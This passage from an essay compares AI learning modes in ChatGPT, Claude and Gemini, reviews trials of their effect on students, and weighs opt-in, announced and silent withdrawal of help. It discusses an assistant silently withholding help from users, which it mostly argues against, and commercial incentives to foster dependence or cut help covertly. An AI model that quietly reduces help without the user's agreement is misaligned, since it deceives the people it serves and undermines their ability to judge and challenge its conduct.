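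OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that teenagers can set these hours for themselves, which is a mild form of self-binding. ChatGPT also redirects teenagers to study mode when they seem to be taking a shortcut on homework. Software therefore has to infer what a teenager is trying to do and, if she hasn't given her age, whether she is a teenager.

A linked teenager can't change the settings a parent manages, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. But eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens* reports that the teenager can unlink the account, and that the parent is notified if this happens. Study hours also don't apply to existing conversations.

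Claude's Learning mode guides users towards their own solution. Anthropic first offered it only to Claude for Education users, then added it to a menu for everyone, as Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs* reported. Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills* says the company is removing that menu. Users who want Learning now have to find it in a directory, install it and activate it in a conversation. Those who do probably want it, but a student who doesn't know it exists is now less likely to come across it.

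Gemini users click a Guided Learning button, according to Google's *Use learning tools in Gemini Apps*. In August 2026, Google opened Gemini in Google Classroom to students of all ages whose administrators had granted access (Google, 2026).

None of these companies describes a mode that steadily reduces help as the user improves. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) says that study mode adjusts to a user's level through questions and memory of past chats, and that the company was exploring ways to track progress across conversations. OpenAI currently advises users who find study mode too basic to ask for something harder. Google's *Supporting students with connected AI tools for more personalized learning* (Kirtikar and Walport, 2026) describes study notebooks that turn Gemini into "an adaptive learning platform," but a program can adapt its material without reducing its help.

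Companies have run randomized trials of these modes, with fairly good results. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes one with more than 300 college students, some of whom prepared for exams with study mode while others used ordinary online resources without AI. Those offered study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics. The groups showed no clear difference in neuroscience, where technical problems reduced some students' study time.

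Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a larger trial with 1,763 students in Sierra Leone. Half of the 48 mathematics classes used Guided Learning in some of their lessons for eight weeks, and the rest had their usual lessons. Guided Learning students improved by 0.258 standard deviations more (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.488). Stronger students gained more, and the estimates imply a gain of only about 0.06 standard deviations for a student who started one standard deviation below average. Google and Fab AI suspect that motivation, reading skills and digital skills limited weaker students' gains.

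Students in Sierra Leone focused on getting direct answers in only 5% of conversations, far less often than the students in Kapoor and colleagues' study used the solution button. The teachers in Sierra Leone planned the lessons, had students work in pairs and led a discussion afterwards. People may accept guidance more readily when a teacher has made it part of a lesson.

Neither trial shows that withholding answers helps, because neither compared the guided chatbot with an ordinary one. Bastani and colleagues made that comparison and got better results with the version that gave hints. Hou and colleagues cite an experiment in which an unrestricted assistant and a tutor that couldn't write code both raised task scores, but neither increased learning. Contractor and Reyes found that an ordinary chatbot improved unassisted test results, especially for middle-performing students. Withdrawing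 help from everyone by default could take that benefit away.

### Opt-in, announced and silent withdrawal

| | Opt-in | Announced and reversible | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The user | The system, with a notice | The system |
| What happens if she isn't ready | She turns it off | She restores the help | She struggles and may blame herself |
| What happens before a deadline | She leaves it off | She restores the help | She may lose time before she notices |
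| Main weakness | People who would benefit may never choose it | People may restore the help out of habit | She hasn't agreed to it |

An assistant can reasonably withhold small amounts of help without saying so in a study mode that the user has chosen, but it shouldn't do this while she is using it to get her work done. The best argument for silent withdrawal is that good human tutors don't announce every hint they hold back, and that announcing them might distract the learner. But their pupils know they are in a lesson, and someone who has agreed to be taught has agreed to small adjustments like these.

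Silent withdrawal can also corrupt the user model. If the scripts get less complete for no apparent reason, the Python learner may start getting them from another assistant. The first assistant then receives fewer requests and could conclude that she has improved. If it instead announces the change and gives her a button to restore the help, her use of the button is evidence of what she still needs or wants.

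The best default for a general assistant seems to be to announce the withdrawal and make it reversible for users who have said they want to learn, and to make it opt-in for everyone else. The assistant could tell the Python learner that it will leave the plotting step to her next time, and let her bring back the full script with one click. Many people would click, but only 14% of Kapoor and colleagues' students used the solution button on every task. Kapoor and colleagues also suggest releasing solutions to students who have been stuck for a long time, which would discourage habitual clicking without leaving anyone stuck. The fading experiments varied how much help learners received, but not whether the program told them about the change, so they can't show which form of withdrawal teaches people most.

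Companies have commercial reasons not to withdraw help. A user who can't work without an assistant is likely to keep paying for it, and one who gets a hint when she wanted a script can easily switch to a competitor. But learning modes can also attract customers. *New Gemini app tools to help students learn, understand and study* (Shen, 2025) announced Google's learning tools together with a free year of its AI Pro plan for students in five countries.

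Guidance can also increase use. Hou and colleagues' participants sent the ladder tutor more than three times as many messages as the one that answered on request. A company that measured success by the number of messages would prefer the ladder tutor even if nobody learned more from it. Carroll and colleagues expect economic incentives to conflict often with users' well-being, which makes it even harder to choose a good objective.

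Companies could also save money by giving less help, since a short hint usually costs less to generate than a complete script. If they reduced help without telling users, users couldn't know whether the purpose was to teach them or to cut costs. A notice explaining the reason, with a button to restore the help, would at least let users challenge the decision.
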